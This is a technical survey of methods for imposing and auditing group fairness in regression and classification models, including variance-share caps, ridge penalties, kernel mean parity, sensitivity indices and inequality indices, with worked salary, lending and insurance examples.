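Komiyama, Takeda and colleagues (2018), in *Nonconvex Optimization for Regression with Fairness Constraints*, replaced exact equality with an adjustable limit. They cap the share of the variance of the predictions that the sensitive attributes explain. Their method accepts several attributes at once, and these can be numeric or categorical. After subtracting the mean from every variable, it has three steps:

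1. Regress each feature in X on S and keep the residuals, U. These are the part of the features that a linear function of S cannot predict.
2. Write the predictor as g = S·a + U·b, with one set of coefficients for the sensitive attributes and another for the residuals.
3. Choose a and b to minimize the squared error, subject to the cap.

Suppose a model predicts salaries from sex and experience. It adds $2,000 for each year of experience and $3,000 for being a man. Men average 10 years of experience and women average 6, so the gap between the average predictions for men and women is $3,000 + 4 × $2,000 = $11,000. If the employer deleted sex from the model and refitted it, a gap of more than $8,000 would remain, because experience differs between the sexes.

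In the rewritten model, U is a person's experience relative to the average for their own sex. The coefficient on sex is then the whole $11,000 gap, so setting it to zero closes the gap. A woman with 8 years of experience then gets the same prediction as a man with 12, since both have two years more than the average for their sex.

Because U is uncorrelated with S, the variances of the two parts add up, and the share that S explains is

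share = Var(S·a) / (Var(S·a) + Var(U·b))

The cap is share ≤ r, where r lies between 0 and 1. At r = 0 the coefficients on S must all be zero, and at r = 1 there is no constraint. The share is the coefficient of determination, or R², of a regression of the predictions on S. With a single numeric or two-valued attribute, it is the squared correlation, so r = 0.01 allows a correlation of up to 0.1, and r = 0.05 up to about 0.22.

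### When the share equals V(g)/Var(g)

For one categorical attribute, S is a set of indicator variables, each equal to 1 for the members of one group and 0 for everyone else. This is called one-hot encoding. A residual that is uncorrelated with every indicator averages zero in every group, so U·b has no effect on the group averages. S·a must therefore equal m(S) − μ, and its variance is V(g). Hence

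share = V(g) / Var(g)

which is the first-order Sobol' index again.

With two categorical attributes, the share of variance explained can miss differences between their combinations. Suppose white men and Black women have an average score of 0.6, white women and Black men have an average of 0.4, and all four groups are the same size. Men and women then both average 0.5, and so do white and Black people. If S contains one indicator for sex and one for race, the share is zero, even though the standard deviation of the four group averages is 0.1. Adding an indicator for the combination of sex and race to S would reveal the difference.

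For a numeric attribute, the share measures only linear dependence. If the average prediction is 0.4 at age 20, 0.6 at age 45 and 0.4 at age 70, with equal numbers of people at each age, the straight line fitted to these averages is flat. The share is therefore zero, although the standard deviation of the averages is about 0.09. *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* (Scutari, Panero and Proissl, 2021) describes r = 0 as making predictions independent of S, but in general this guarantees only zero correlation.

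Komiyama and colleagues note this problem, giving the example of a deal that favours people in the middle of the age range. To address it, they replace S and X with many nonlinear functions of them before the first step, so the cap applies to everything that a combination of those functions of S can explain.

### An exact solution to a nonconvex problem

The set of coefficients that the cap allows is not convex, meaning that the midpoint of two allowed points may not be allowed. This makes optimization much harder, because standard methods that improve the coefficients step by step may miss the best solution. For example, suppose the model has one sensitive attribute S with coefficient a and one residual feature with coefficient b, both variables have variance 1, and r = 1/2. The cap then requires |a| ≤ |b|. The coefficients (a, b) = (1, 1) and (1, −1) both satisfy it, but their midpoint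 (1, 0) does not, because all of the variation in its predictions comes from S.

Komiyama and colleagues get around this by rewriting the problem. Let Q be the squared error, apart from a constant, and write the cap as F ≤ 0, where

F = (1 − r)·Var(S·a) − r·Var(U·b)

The minus sign in front of Var(U·b) makes the problem nonconvex. It can be replaced with the problem of minimizing a number γ subject to Q ≤ γ and Q + F/r ≤ γ. For any allowed choice of coefficients, F ≤ 0, so the first inequality implies the second. In Q + F/r, the term −Var(U·b) cancels with the same term in Q, so both inequalities are convex. The region they define is provably the convex hull of the original one, the smallest convex region that contains it. Minimizing γ over the hull gives the same value as over the original region, and standard software can find the solution.

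Without further penalties on the coefficients, there is also a simple geometric answer. Let B and W be the standard deviations of S·a and U·b in the unconstrained fit. For a categorical attribute, these are the between-group and within-group standard deviations. The cheapest adjustment multiplies all of a by one factor and all of b by another. If the new standard deviations are B′ and W′, then

added error = (B′ − B)² + (W′ − W)²

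The cap requires B′ ≤ √(r/(1 − r))·W′. Standard deviations cannot be negative, so the allowed region is now a wedge, which is convex. If the unconstrained fit violates the cap, the solution is the nearest point on the wedge's edge:

B′ = √r·k and W′ = √(1 − r)·k, where k = √r·B + √(1 − r)·W

### What changes when the cap is a share

A cap on the share of variance explained by S does not limit the gap between the group averages, because the share also depends on the spread within groups, as in the lending example. For two groups of equal size, the gap is 2·√share times the standard deviation of all predictions. If S explains 4 percent of the variance, the gap is 0.02 when that standard deviation is 0.05, and 0.10 when it is 0.25.

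Because of the division, the optimizer can also meet the cap by increasing the variance within groups. Suppose B is $3,000 and W is $4,000 in a salary model, so that S explains 36 percent of the variance. With r = 0.1, the formula gives B′ = $1,500 and W′ = $4,500. The gap between groups halves, but differences within each group grow by an eighth. An employee whose prediction was $4,000 above the group average is now $4,500 above it, although nothing in the data supports the increase.

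Scutari and colleagues observed this behaviour in a simulated example and found it hard to interpret. As they loosened the cap from r = 0, the coefficients on the residual features rose above their least-squares values, levelled off around r = 0.3 and then fell back. The cap stopped binding at about r = 0.85. The geometric solution predicts this pattern. If S explains 85 percent of the variance in the unconstrained fit, the coefficients on U peak at r ≈ 0.31, where they are 79 percent above their least-squares values.

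A direct cap on V(g) has no such side effect, since widening the differences within groups does not lower V. But a share has no units, so r = 0.05 means the same for salaries as for crime rates, and the user does not need to know what size of gap is realistic.

Komiyama and colleagues tested their method on four datasets, each with two sensitive attributes:

| Dataset | Records | Outcome | Sensitive attributes |
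|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | Violent crime rate of a US community | Shares of Black and foreign-born residents |
| COMPAS | 5,855 | Reoffending within two years | Gender, race |
| National Longitudinal Survey of Youth | 7,244 | Income in 1990 | Gender, age |
| Law school survey | 20,798 | Grade average | Race, age |

Loosening the cap reduced the error on all four datasets until the model had used all the predictive power of S. Nonlinear functions of the residual features clearly reduced the error on COMPAS and the law school data but not on the other two. Nonlinear functions of S clearly reduced it further only on the law school data, where one attribute was age. On the income data, the model relied more on gender than on age because gender predicted income better. A joint cap permits this because it keeps each attribute's own share of the variance at or below r but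 does not control how the dependence is divided between the attributes.

### A ridge penalty on the sensitive attributes

Scutari and colleagues kept the cap on the share but changed how the model meets it. Ridge regression adds λ times the sum of the squared coefficients to the squared error, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. They apply this penalty only to a, the coefficients on S. Since S and U are uncorrelated, the solution separates:

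a = (SᵀS + λI)⁻¹Sᵀy and b = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀy

The coefficients on U are now ordinary least-squares estimates that do not depend on r. If the unconstrained fit already satisfies the cap, λ is zero. Otherwise the method increases λ until

Var(S·a) = r/(1 − r)·Var(U·b)

The left side falls steadily as λ grows, so a search over one number finds the answer. The salary example, in thousands of dollars, shows how the methods differ:

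| Rule | SD between groups | SD within groups | Share due to S | Added squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 3.00 | 4.00 | 36% | 0 |
| Komiyama and colleagues, r = 0.1 | 1.50 | 4.50 | 10% | 2.50 |
| Ridge penalty, r = 0.1 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 10% | 2.78 |
| Direct cap on V, SD at most 1.5 | 1.50 | 4.00 | 12% | 2.25 |

For the same r, the ridge penalty leaves a smaller gap between groups than the optimal solution does, but adds more error. If the penalty shrinks all the coefficients on S by the same factor, its added error is exactly 1/(1 − r) times that of the optimal solution. At r = 0.01, the added error is about 1 percent larger, a difference few users would notice.

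With more than two groups, the ridge penalty also shrinks small groups' distances from the model's intercept by a larger proportion. If S has an indicator for every group, the penalty multiplies each group's distance by n/(n + λ), where n is the number of people in the group. Suppose the lender's three groups contain 100 applicants in total and have average scores of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30. With λ = 30, the averages become 0.482, 0.449 and 0.410. Shrinking every deviation by the same factor to reach the same V would raise the smallest group's average only to 0.399. The penalty therefore partly offsets the low weight V gives to small groups, though Scutari and colleagues did not design it for that purpose.

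They also found a flaw in the original experiments. Komiyama and colleagues computed the residuals in the first step with ridge regression, which leaves them correlated with S. The formula for the share assumes no correlation, so it gives the wrong value. In the simulated example, the relative error was 3 to 5 percent for caps of 0.01 and 0.02, and up to 16 percent for a cap of 0.10.

Scutari and colleagues then compared the methods on the same four data sources and on a set of 1,000 German loans, using 50 rounds of ten-fold cross-validation. At r = 0 the two methods produce the same model. For every larger r they tested, the ridge version predicted new data more accurately, although the difference was negligible on the crime and loan data.

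The ridge version often had a lower error on the training data as well. That should be impossible if the other method finds the exact optimum, because the ridge solution also satisfies the cap. The cause is probably numerical. The exactness proof assumes that the covariance matrix of S has full rank, but in four of the five datasets this matrix was almost singular, so some combination of the sensitive attributes hardly varied. The results are therefore evidence that the ridge version is more robust in practice, and do not contradict the theory.

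The paper also tests a linear model by Zafar and colleagues that limits the covariance between the predictions and each sensitive attribute separately. At r = 0, it predicted the same value for everyone. This is odd, because zero covariance imposes only one linear equation per attribute, and with many features, plenty of useful models satisfy a few such equations. The failure was probably caused more by the software than by the constraint.

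### Generalized linear models

Generalized linear models extend linear regression to other kinds of outcome, such as yes/no events and counts. Logistic regression, for example, fits a linear score and converts it into a probability. Scutari and colleagues carried the ridge penalty over to these models by replacing variance with deviance, a measure of poor fit equal to −2 times the log-likelihood. If D(a, b) is the deviance of the fitted model, the cap becomes

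(D(a, b) − D(0, b)) / (D(a, b) − D(0, 0)) ≤ r

The denominator is the improvement in fit over a model with no features, and the numerator is the part of that improvement that disappears without the sensitive attributes.

This cap no longer corresponds to V for the predicted probabilities. At r = 0 the linear scores are uncorrelated with S, but the conversion to probabilities is not linear, so groups with the same average score can have different average probabilities. If everyone in one group has a score of −2, the group's average probability is 12 percent. If half of another group has a score of −4 and half a score of 0, the average score is also −2, but the average probability is 26 percent.

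Tests on three datasets compared the method with a logistic model by Zafar and colleagues, using the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. The ridge version scored higher for r up to 0.05 on COMPAS and on Adult, US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. The two methods performed equally well on data from a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing, which had only one sensitive attribute. This is consistent with the advantage coming from controlling several attributes jointly.

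*Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Lin and Booth, 2026) addresses the case where S was not recorded. Lin and Booth assume that some features follow different distributions in different groups, and fit a mixture model to estimate each person's probability of belonging to each group. These probabilities replace S in the regression that produces the residuals. For numeric outcomes, they then cap the share of variance that the estimated groups explain. For yes/no outcomes, they penalize the correlation between the predicted outcome probabilities and the estimated groups. If there are more features than records, they first use an existing procedure, SEMMS, to select a small set of useful features.

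They also calculated how much predictive power a linear model loses if the true S is available and the model uses only the residuals. Suppose two groups with shares p and 1 − p differ by d in the average of a single feature, and the outcome rises by β for each unit of that feature. The R² for the outcome Y falls by

β²·p(1 − p)·d² / Var(Y)

The numerator is V for the unconstrained predictor, so this ratio is the accuracy lost by requiring mean parity, as a fraction of the outcome's variance. The loss can be large. In a simulation with two additional features, the residuals explained 13 percent of the variance in the outcome when the group averages were 6 units apart, and about 5 percent when they were 10 units apart.

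Another simulation combined the cap with feature selection by SEMMS, using 100 records and 104 features, four of which determined the outcome. SEMMS usually selected those four. But when the groups were far apart and an irrelevant feature differed even more between them than the relevant ones did, SEMMS included it in about half of the runs, and the error rose. Strong group differences can therefore distort feature selection before the fairness constraint has any effect.

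Lin and Booth tested the cap on the share only in simulations. Their experiments on real data used the correlation penalty:

| Dataset and model | Accuracy | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, no constraint | 0.856 | 0.089 |
| Adult, constraint with true S | 0.845 | 0.058 |
| Adult, penalty with estimated S | 0.837 | 0.058 |
| COMPAS, no constraint | 0.681 | 0.171 |
| COMPAS, constraint with true S | 0.674 | 0.122 |
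| COMPAS, penalty with estimated S | 0.678 | 0.132 |

The penalty reduced the gap by 35 percent on Adult and 23 percent on COMPAS, nearly as much as a constraint that used the true groups. This is surprisingly good given how poor the estimates of S were. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.70 for sex on Adult and 0.62 for race on COMPAS. However, Lin and Booth report the demographic parity gap and a distance between the averages of estimated groups in the same column, so the figures may not be directly comparable. They also warn that errors in the estimated groups may limit the protection of the real groups.

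### Mean parity in a kernel space

Wei and Li return to exact mean parity and extend it to nonlinear models. They work in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. A kernel κ(z, z′) is a function that measures how similar two data points are, where z stands for a person's features and group together. The space contains functions of the form

g(z) = Σ wᵢ·κ(z, zᵢ)

and limits of such functions. To predict for a new person, g adds up that person's similarities to known people, each multiplied by a weight. The space also has an inner product, written ⟨f, g⟩, which gives functions lengths and angles, as if they were arrows. The value of g at z is the inner product of g with the function κ(·, z), so curved functions can be handled with the tools of linear algebra.

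Group averages then become inner products as well. Let k(s) be the average of the functions κ(·, z) over everyone in group s, and let k̄ be the average over the whole population. The average prediction in group s is ⟨g, k(s)⟩, so mean parity means that

⟨g, k(s) − k̄⟩ = 0 for every s

A function is therefore fair if it is orthogonal to each direction k(s) − k̄. Sums and multiples of fair functions are also fair, so the fair functions form a subspace of the original space. The number of excluded directions is always smaller than the number of groups, and with two groups there is only one.

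Wei and Li estimate these directions from the data and convert them into perpendicular directions of length 1, θ₁ to θₘ. Any function can then be made fair by subtracting its component along each one:

Pg = g − Σ ⟨g, θⱼ⟩·θⱼ

Applying P to the unconstrained solution would give a fair function, but usually not the most accurate one, because the remaining components could be refitted to make up for the loss. The best fair function is

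g_fair = P(PΣP)†Ph

Here Σ corresponds to the matrix M in linear regression, h is the average of Y·κ(·, z), and † denotes the pseudo-inverse, which exists even when the ordinary inverse does not. Without P, the formula reduces to ordinary least squares, Σ†h.

To relax the constraint, they require each group's deviation from the overall average to be a fraction α of its deviation under the unconstrained solution g*. The best function is then a blend:

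g_α = (1 − α)·g_fair + α·g*

Its error exceeds that of g* by (1 − α)² times the increase in error that full mean parity would cause. A tolerance of ε corresponds to α = √(ε/V(g*)), the same shrinkage factor as in the earlier formula for a cap on V. Wei and Li prefer this form to a limit on total unfairness because it shows what happens to every group. It also takes little computation, since two regressions produce the whole trade-off curve. But with three or more groups and a model that does not use S, shrinking all deviations equally does not always meet a cap on V with the smallest increase in error.

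They tested the method on synthetic data and on three real datasets, with 80 percent of the records for training and 20 percent for testing. The average squared errors on the test data were:

| Dataset | Same prediction for everyone | Mean parity, linear | Mean parity, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (2,000 records) | 0.184 | 0.133 | 0.123 |
| Law school (2,000 records) | 0.0103 | 0.0095 | 0.0093 |
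| Communities and Crime (1,994 records) | 0.0536 | 0.0344 | 0.0332 |

The kernel versions did only slightly better than the linear ones. On the law school data, the kernel model's error was 0.0050 on the training records but 0.0093 on the test records, a clear sign of overfitting. Leaving S out of the linear model raised the test error by about 2 percent on Adult and the law school data, and by 17 percent on the crime data.

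The method removed the gap between group averages completely on the training data but not on the test data. The paper's disparity measure, which equals this gap when there are two groups, was about 3 points on the test data for Adult, 2 points for the crime data and half a point for the law school data. Much of the remaining gap may be due to chance. With 400 people in the Adult test set, even a predictor with no gap in the population would typically show a gap of about 2 points.

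Other baselines included the method of Komiyama and colleagues and regressions with fairness penalties. For linear models, the mean parity method matched the trade-off curves of the penalized regressions. It had a lower error than Komiyama and colleagues' method on the crime data when the fairness constraint was loose. For kernel models, the ranking was less clear, and the competing methods sometimes had slightly lower test errors. A method for full demographic parity had a larger error than the mean parity method and took almost 200 times as long, although its gap between group averages on the test data was sometimes smaller.

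On the crime data, Wei and Li also combined up to four binary attributes: race, median income, household size and median family income. They treated each combination as its own group, giving up to 16 groups, so a disparity confined to one combination would count. The main obstacle to wider use is that the method needs the similarity between every pair of training records, so doubling the number of records quadruples the table of similarities.

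## Sensitivity indices and inequality indices as audit measures

The share of variance that S explains can also be used to audit a finished model. The auditor often needs only the model's predictions and each person's group, and does not have to retrain the model or look inside it. Two proposals split the variance of a model's output for this purpose, one from sensitivity analysis and one from the economics of income inequality.

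### First-order and total indices

The first-order Sobol' index, V(g)/Var(g), leaves out any effect that S has only in combination with other inputs. The total index includes those effects. If S and X are independent, it is

E[Var(g|X)] / Var(g)

Here Var(g|X) is the variation among people with the same features, which can only come from S. It is zero for a predictor that does not use S.

In data about people, S and X are rarely independent. Bénesse and colleagues therefore use four indices that Mara and Tarantola developed for correlated inputs. The definitions use two new variables, R and Z. R is the part of X that is independent of S, such as a person's rank in experience among their own sex. Z is the part of S that is independent of X.

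| Index of S | Numerator | Includes effects through correlated features | Includes interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | Var(E[g\|S]) | Yes | No |
| Total | E[Var(g\|R)] | Yes | Yes |
| Independent first-order | Var(E[g\|Z]) | No | No |
| Independent total | E[Var(g\|X)] | No | Yes |

All four have Var(g) as the denominator. The total index is never smaller than the other three.

### Which fairness notion each variance matches

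Bénesse and colleagues match four common fairness notions to variances that should be zero:

| Notion | Requirement | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Predictions do not depend on S | Var(E[g\|S]) |
| Avoiding disparate treatment | People with the same X get the same prediction, whatever their S | E[Var(g\|X)] |
| Equalized odds | Among people with the same outcome Y, predictions do not depend on S | E[Var(E[g\|S,Y] \| Y)] |
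| Equality of errors | The average loss ℓ is the same in every group | Var(E[ℓ\|S]) |

They call the second variance the total index, but by their own definitions it is the independent total index when S and X are correlated.

For yes/no decisions and two groups, the match with statistical parity follows from the formula V = p(1 − p)·d², where d is the parity gap, the difference between the groups' approval rates. The variance is therefore zero exactly when the rates are equal.

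The other three cases follow from the same formula. For equality of errors, d is the difference between the groups' error rates. For equalized odds, one applies the formula separately to each outcome and averages the results, weighted by how common each outcome is. If 5 percent of borrowers default, a gap among defaulters has a weight of only 0.05.

For disparate treatment, one fixes the features x. Let q(x) be the probability that a person with these features belongs to group 1. Then

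Var(g | X = x) = q(x)(1 − q(x)) · (g(x,1) − g(x,0))²

By this formula, a low independent total index can mean either that the model hardly uses S or that X nearly determines S. Suppose half of the employees are men and a salary model adds $3,000 for being a man. If the other features carry no information about sex, the standard deviation due to this bonus is $1,500. If they identify everyone's sex with 99 percent certainty, it is about $300, although the model still adds $3,000.

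### Direct use, correlated features and interactions

*Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what happens when a company deletes S from its model. A feature X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a person with X = x belongs to group 1 with probability x. The expected claim is 1/2 + X + S. A price equal to the expected claim has a first-order index of 0.89 and an independent total index of 0.33.

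If the insurer may not use S, the most accurate price is 1/2 + 2X. The coefficient on X doubles because a high X now also indicates that a customer probably belongs to group 1. The independent total index falls to zero, but the first-order index is still 0.33, and the gap between the groups' average prices only halves, from 4/3 to 2/3.

Bénesse and colleagues use the term "bouncing effect" for an influence that passes through other features. They illustrate it with college admissions, where gender may affect applicants' choice of department and some departments are harder to get into. If admissions officers never consider gender itself, the independent total index is zero, but the first-order index can be positive. Whether that is unfair depends on whether one accepts department choice as a legitimate reason for the difference.

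Interactions cause the opposite problem, as in the earlier example where average scores differed only between combinations of sex and race. Suppose two independent sensitive attributes, S₁ and S₂, each equal 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the prediction is S₁ × S₂. Each attribute has a first-order index of 0 but a total index of 1, and the first-order index of the pair is also 1.

The paper also states that a total index of zero for S₁ guarantees fairness for every combination that includes S₁. This is true only of interactions. If the prediction is S₂, the total index of S₁ is zero, but predictions still differ across the four combinations of S₁ and S₂.

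Later work uses these tools to find the sources of a disparity. *How Biased are Your Features?* (Ghosh, Basu and Meel, 2023) applies global sensitivity analysis to compute how much individual features and their combinations contribute to a classifier's bias.

### Experiments with the indices

Bénesse and colleagues first tested their estimators on simulated data with normally distributed X and S, both with variance 1. The exact values for S are:

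| Output | Correlation of X and S | First-order index | Independent total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2X | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.7X + 0.3S | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 0.7X + 0.3S | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

All of these values lay within the 95 percent confidence intervals of the estimates.

The paper's interpretation of the difference between the indices in the second row as the influence of S through X is too simple. When S rises by one unit, the expected output rises by 0.65, of which 0.30 is direct and 0.35 comes through X. The direct path accounts for nearly half of the effect, but the independent total index is only a sixth of the first-order index. This is because variances square the effects, and the independent index includes only the variation in S that X cannot predict. The indices can show that both paths exist, but their ratio does not show how much of the gap each one causes.

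For real data, the paper switches to Cramér–von Mises indices. These replace the prediction with a variable that shows whether it is below a cut-off t. The index averages the between-group variance of this variable over all cut-offs and divides by the average total variance:

∫ Var(P(g ≤ t | S)) dF(t) / ∫ Var(1{g ≤ t}) dF(t)

where F is the distribution of all predictions. The index is zero only under full demographic parity, so it also detects differences in spread and shape that V misses.

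On the Adult dataset, which has 48,842 people and 14 attributes, they audited a gradient-boosting classifier, which combines many small decision trees. Age had the largest difference between its ordinary and independent indices, so it acted mostly through correlated variables such as education and marital status. Sex also acted largely through other variables, so deleting it would not make the classifier fair. Race had a lower index than sex, which agrees with an earlier study that found disparate impact ratios (lower means more unequal) of 0.34 to 0.37 for sex and 0.54 to 0.63 for ethnic origin.

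In an audit of the COMPAS risk scores of 7,214 defendants, age and the number of previous crimes influenced the scores, while gender and ethnicity had almost no influence. But race did influence the accuracy of the predictions, as measured by the same index. The result of the audit therefore depended on whether it examined the predictions or their errors.

The independent indices on COMPAS were zero for every variable, including age and previous crimes. The paper concludes that the algorithm does not rely on any single variable, but the blind spot described above could also explain the zeros. The method requires continuous inputs, so the researchers added noise to the binary variables and approximated the dependence between variables with a normal distribution. These steps make small differences between the indices hard to interpret.

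### Unfairness as inequality

Economists have long used inequality indices to measure how unequally a society distributes income. In *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) apply these indices to algorithms to decide which of two unfair algorithms is worse. They assign each person a nonnegative benefit b and measure how unequal the benefits are.

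The definition of the benefit determines the fairness notion. For statistical parity, b is 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. For equal accuracy, b is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. For fairness between individuals, they propose

b = decision − deserved decision + 1

so a person gets 2 for an undeserved approval, 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an undeserved refusal.

They measure inequality with generalized entropy indices. For n people with mean benefit μ, the index of order α is

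GE(α) = 1/(nα(α − 1)) · Σ [(bᵢ/μ)^α − 1]

for any α other than 0 or 1. These indices fall when some benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, provided that the two do not change places. They also split exactly into a between-group and a within-group part, which the better-known Gini index does not.

For order 2, the formula simplifies to

GE(2) = (E[b²]/μ² − 1)/2 = Var(b)/(2μ²)

To calculate the between-group part, one replaces each person's benefit with the average of their group, E[b|S]. The overall mean is still μ, so this part equals

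Var(E[b|S]) / (2μ²)

The within-group part is a weighted sum of the groups' own indices. A group with share p(s) and mean m(s) has weight p(s)·(m(s)/μ)², and its own index is Var(b|S = s)/(2m(s)²). The m(s)² cancels, leaving

E[Var(b|S)] / (2μ²)

The split is therefore the law of total variance with each term divided by 2μ², so the between-group share is the first-order Sobol' index of b.

### The effect of dividing by the mean

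Dividing by μ² makes the index independent of the units of benefit, but it also affects which algorithm looks worse. Speicher and colleagues compare two classifiers on groups A and B, which make up 70 and 30 percent of the people who should get a negative decision. The first classifier has false positive rates of 80 percent for A and 60 percent for B, and the second has these rates swapped. The between-group part of the index is 0.06 for the first and 0.04 for the second.

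This comes from the mean benefit, although the paper presents it as an effect of group size. The between-group variance is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2² = 0.0084 in both cases, but the mean benefit is 0.26 for the first classifier and 0.34 for the second, because the benefit here is a correct negative decision. If the benefit were a false positive, as an applicant who wants a loan might see it, the index values would be 0.008 and 0.010, and the second classifier would look worse. The first-order Sobol' index avoids this problem because swapping the 0s and 1s does not change it.

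Another of their examples shows that the index can favor a much less accurate classifier. Suppose 30 percent of applicants deserve approval, but nobody can tell which ones. Refusing everyone is right 70 percent of the time, and the individual benefits have a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.21, so the index is 0.21. Approving everyone is right only 30 percent of the time, but the mean rises to 1.7 while the variance stays the same, so the index falls to 0.04. The least unequal classifier is therefore the one that approves everyone, which harms whoever bears the losses from wrong approvals.

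### When equal groups mean less equal individuals

Speicher and colleagues illustrate their individual measure with ten people in three groups and two classifiers. The first makes four mistakes and has an index of 0.2. The second makes six and has an index of 0.3. Splitting these figures by group gives:

| Classifier | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.025 | 0.175 | 0.2 |
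| Second | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The second classifier gives one undeserved approval and one undeserved refusal in each group. These errors cancel in the group average, so the groups look equal even though six of the ten people got the wrong decision.

A general result shows when a trade-off must occur. Suppose that, among all models that reach a required accuracy, model A has the lowest total inequality and model B has the lowest between-group inequality. If B has less between-group inequality than A, it must have more within-group inequality and more total inequality. Otherwise, B would match or beat A on total inequality while having less between-group inequality.

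The result compares two optimal models and does not imply that every reduction in the gap between groups hurts somebody within them. If the benefit is a score, adding a constant to every score in a group closes the gap without changing the variance within the group. Yes/no decisions cannot be shifted this way, because each change moves some people between 0 and 1 and leaves the others where they were.

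They observed the trade-off on COMPAS data with 5,786 defendants. The method of Zafar and colleagues reduces the gap in false negatives between white and non-white defendants. False negatives here are people labelled high-risk who would not have reoffended. As they tightened the constraint, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily. Total inequality also rose over part of the range, and at some settings it exceeded that of the unconstrained classifier.

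How much this matters depends on whether inequality within groups is unfair. When the benefit is approval, that inequality mostly arises because a lender approves some applicants and refuses others, which is the purpose of the model. The individual measure avoids this problem by counting only departures from the deserved decision. But no classifier can predict reoffending perfectly, so some of what the measure counts as unfairness is unavoidable error.

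### What a small share can hide

For logistic regression on COMPAS, the between-group part of inequality never exceeded 0.01, while total inequality reached about 0.6. Speicher and colleagues conclude that methods that target only gaps between groups may address a small fraction of the unfairness. Comparing these two figures exaggerates the contrast, because the maximum of 0.6 matches a classifier that labels everyone high-risk. At accuracies of 65 to 67 percent, their three classifiers had total inequality between 0.13 and 0.15.

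A between-group part of 0.01 is also larger than it looks. The standard deviation of the group averages is then √(2 × 0.01), or about 14 percent of the mean benefit, so the averages of two equal-sized groups would differ by about 28 percent of the mean.

Both proposals also weight groups by size, so they share V's weakness for small groups. Suppose a lender approves 50 percent of the majority and 25 percent of a minority:

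| Minority's share of applicants | First-order Sobol' index | Between-group part of GE(2) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.7% | 0.056 |
| 10% | 2.3% | 0.012 |
| 1% | 0.25% | 0.0012 |
| 0.1% | 0.025% | 0.0001 |

In every row, a minority member is half as likely as a majority member to get a loan, but an auditor who looked only at the indices would see almost no problem in the last two rows.

Lindholm and colleagues provide a real case, a motor insurance portfolio with 165,511 policy-years and five ethnic groups. One group accounts for 9 percent of the insured time and makes 36 claims per 100 policy-years, while the others make 23 to 26. They calculated the first-order index for three ways of setting prices:

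| Price | First-order index |
|---|---|
| Uses ethnicity | 0.089 |
| Omits ethnicity | 0.064 |
| Omits ethnicity and prevents other features from standing in for it | 0.053 |

The first price has an index of only 9 percent. But if it accurately reflects each group's claims, the high-claim group pays about 50 percent more on average than the largest group and accounts for nearly nine tenths of the between-group variance.

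The third price averages the expected claims for each ethnicity with fixed weights, so the insurer cannot use a customer's other features to guess their ethnicity. Its index is still 0.053, which suggests that most of the remaining disparity comes from differences in features that predict claims for other reasons. The first-order index cannot separate these differences from proxy discrimination, so the paper introduces another measure, based on how far a price is from the nearest price that does not rely on guessing ethnicity.

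Calculating the index separately for each age revealed a disparity that the overall figure did not show. For the two prices that omit ethnicity, the index was about 0.3 among drivers around 20 and about 0.05 among those over 40.

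## Continuous sensitive attributes and neural networks

The kernel method of Wei, Li and colleagues averages the predictions within each group, so every group must have enough members. Exact ages and incomes rarely repeat, which leaves most groups with a single member. Splitting each variable into high and low values helps only if there are few variables. Ten demographic variables split this way form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cells, which leaves about two communities per cell in the Communities and Crime data.

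Neural networks add another difficulty because training changes their weights in hundreds or thousands of small steps, and every step changes the predictions and therefore E[g|S]. Komiyama and colleagues' cap on explained variance works with several continuous attributes, but their exact solution applies only to linear and kernel models.

### Averaging over similar people

One remedy is to average over people with similar values of S. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness*, did this for a measure that replaces the squared deviation in V with an absolute one:

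GDP = E|m(S) − μ|

For the lender's three groups, GDP is 4.2 percentage points and the standard deviation of the group averages, √V, is 5.9. GDP never exceeds √V, and for two groups it equals 2p(1 − p)·d.

GDP protects small groups even less than V does. A group with share p at distance δ from the overall average contributes p·δ to GDP, and the other groups' weighted deviations must add up to the same amount in the opposite direction, so GDP is at least 2p·δ. If GDP is limited to one point, a group with a 1 percent share can therefore lie up to 50 points from the average, compared with 9.9 points if √V is limited to one point.

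Jiang and colleagues compare two ways to estimate m(s). A histogram divides the range of S into bins and averages the predictions in each. Kernel smoothing instead takes a weighted average over everyone, in which people with values close to s count most:

m̂(s) = Σ gₙ·K((sₙ − s)/h) / Σ K((sₙ − s)/h)

Here gₙ is the prediction for person n, K is a function that is largest near zero, and the bandwidth h sets how wide a range of s the average covers. For the average at age 40, a 41-year-old counts almost fully and a 60-year-old hardly at all. The final step adds up |m̂(s) − μ̂| over a grid of values of s, weighting each term by the estimated population density at s.

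With N people and a well-chosen bandwidth, the expected squared error of the GDP estimate shrinks at least as fast as N^(−2/3) for the histogram and N^(−4/5) for kernel smoothing. Reducing these bounds tenfold requires about 32 times as much data for the histogram and 18 times as much for the kernel. The histogram was also much more sensitive to the choice of bandwidth in simulations with a known GDP.

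They then added GDP as a penalty when training neural networks. On Adult, with age as the sensitive attribute, the kernel version was over one percentage point more accurate than the alternatives at GDP values below 0.02. On two social-network datasets, it cut GDP by at least 80 percent with a 2 percent loss of accuracy. However, they used the same kernel estimate for both the penalty and the evaluation, which favours the kernel version.

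None of these experiments used more than two sensitive attributes at once. The released code uses 18 grid values per attribute, so ten attributes would need 18¹⁰, or about 3.6 trillion, grid points. Petrulionyte and colleagues calculate that the coordinates alone for a batch of 200 records would take 28.6 petabytes.

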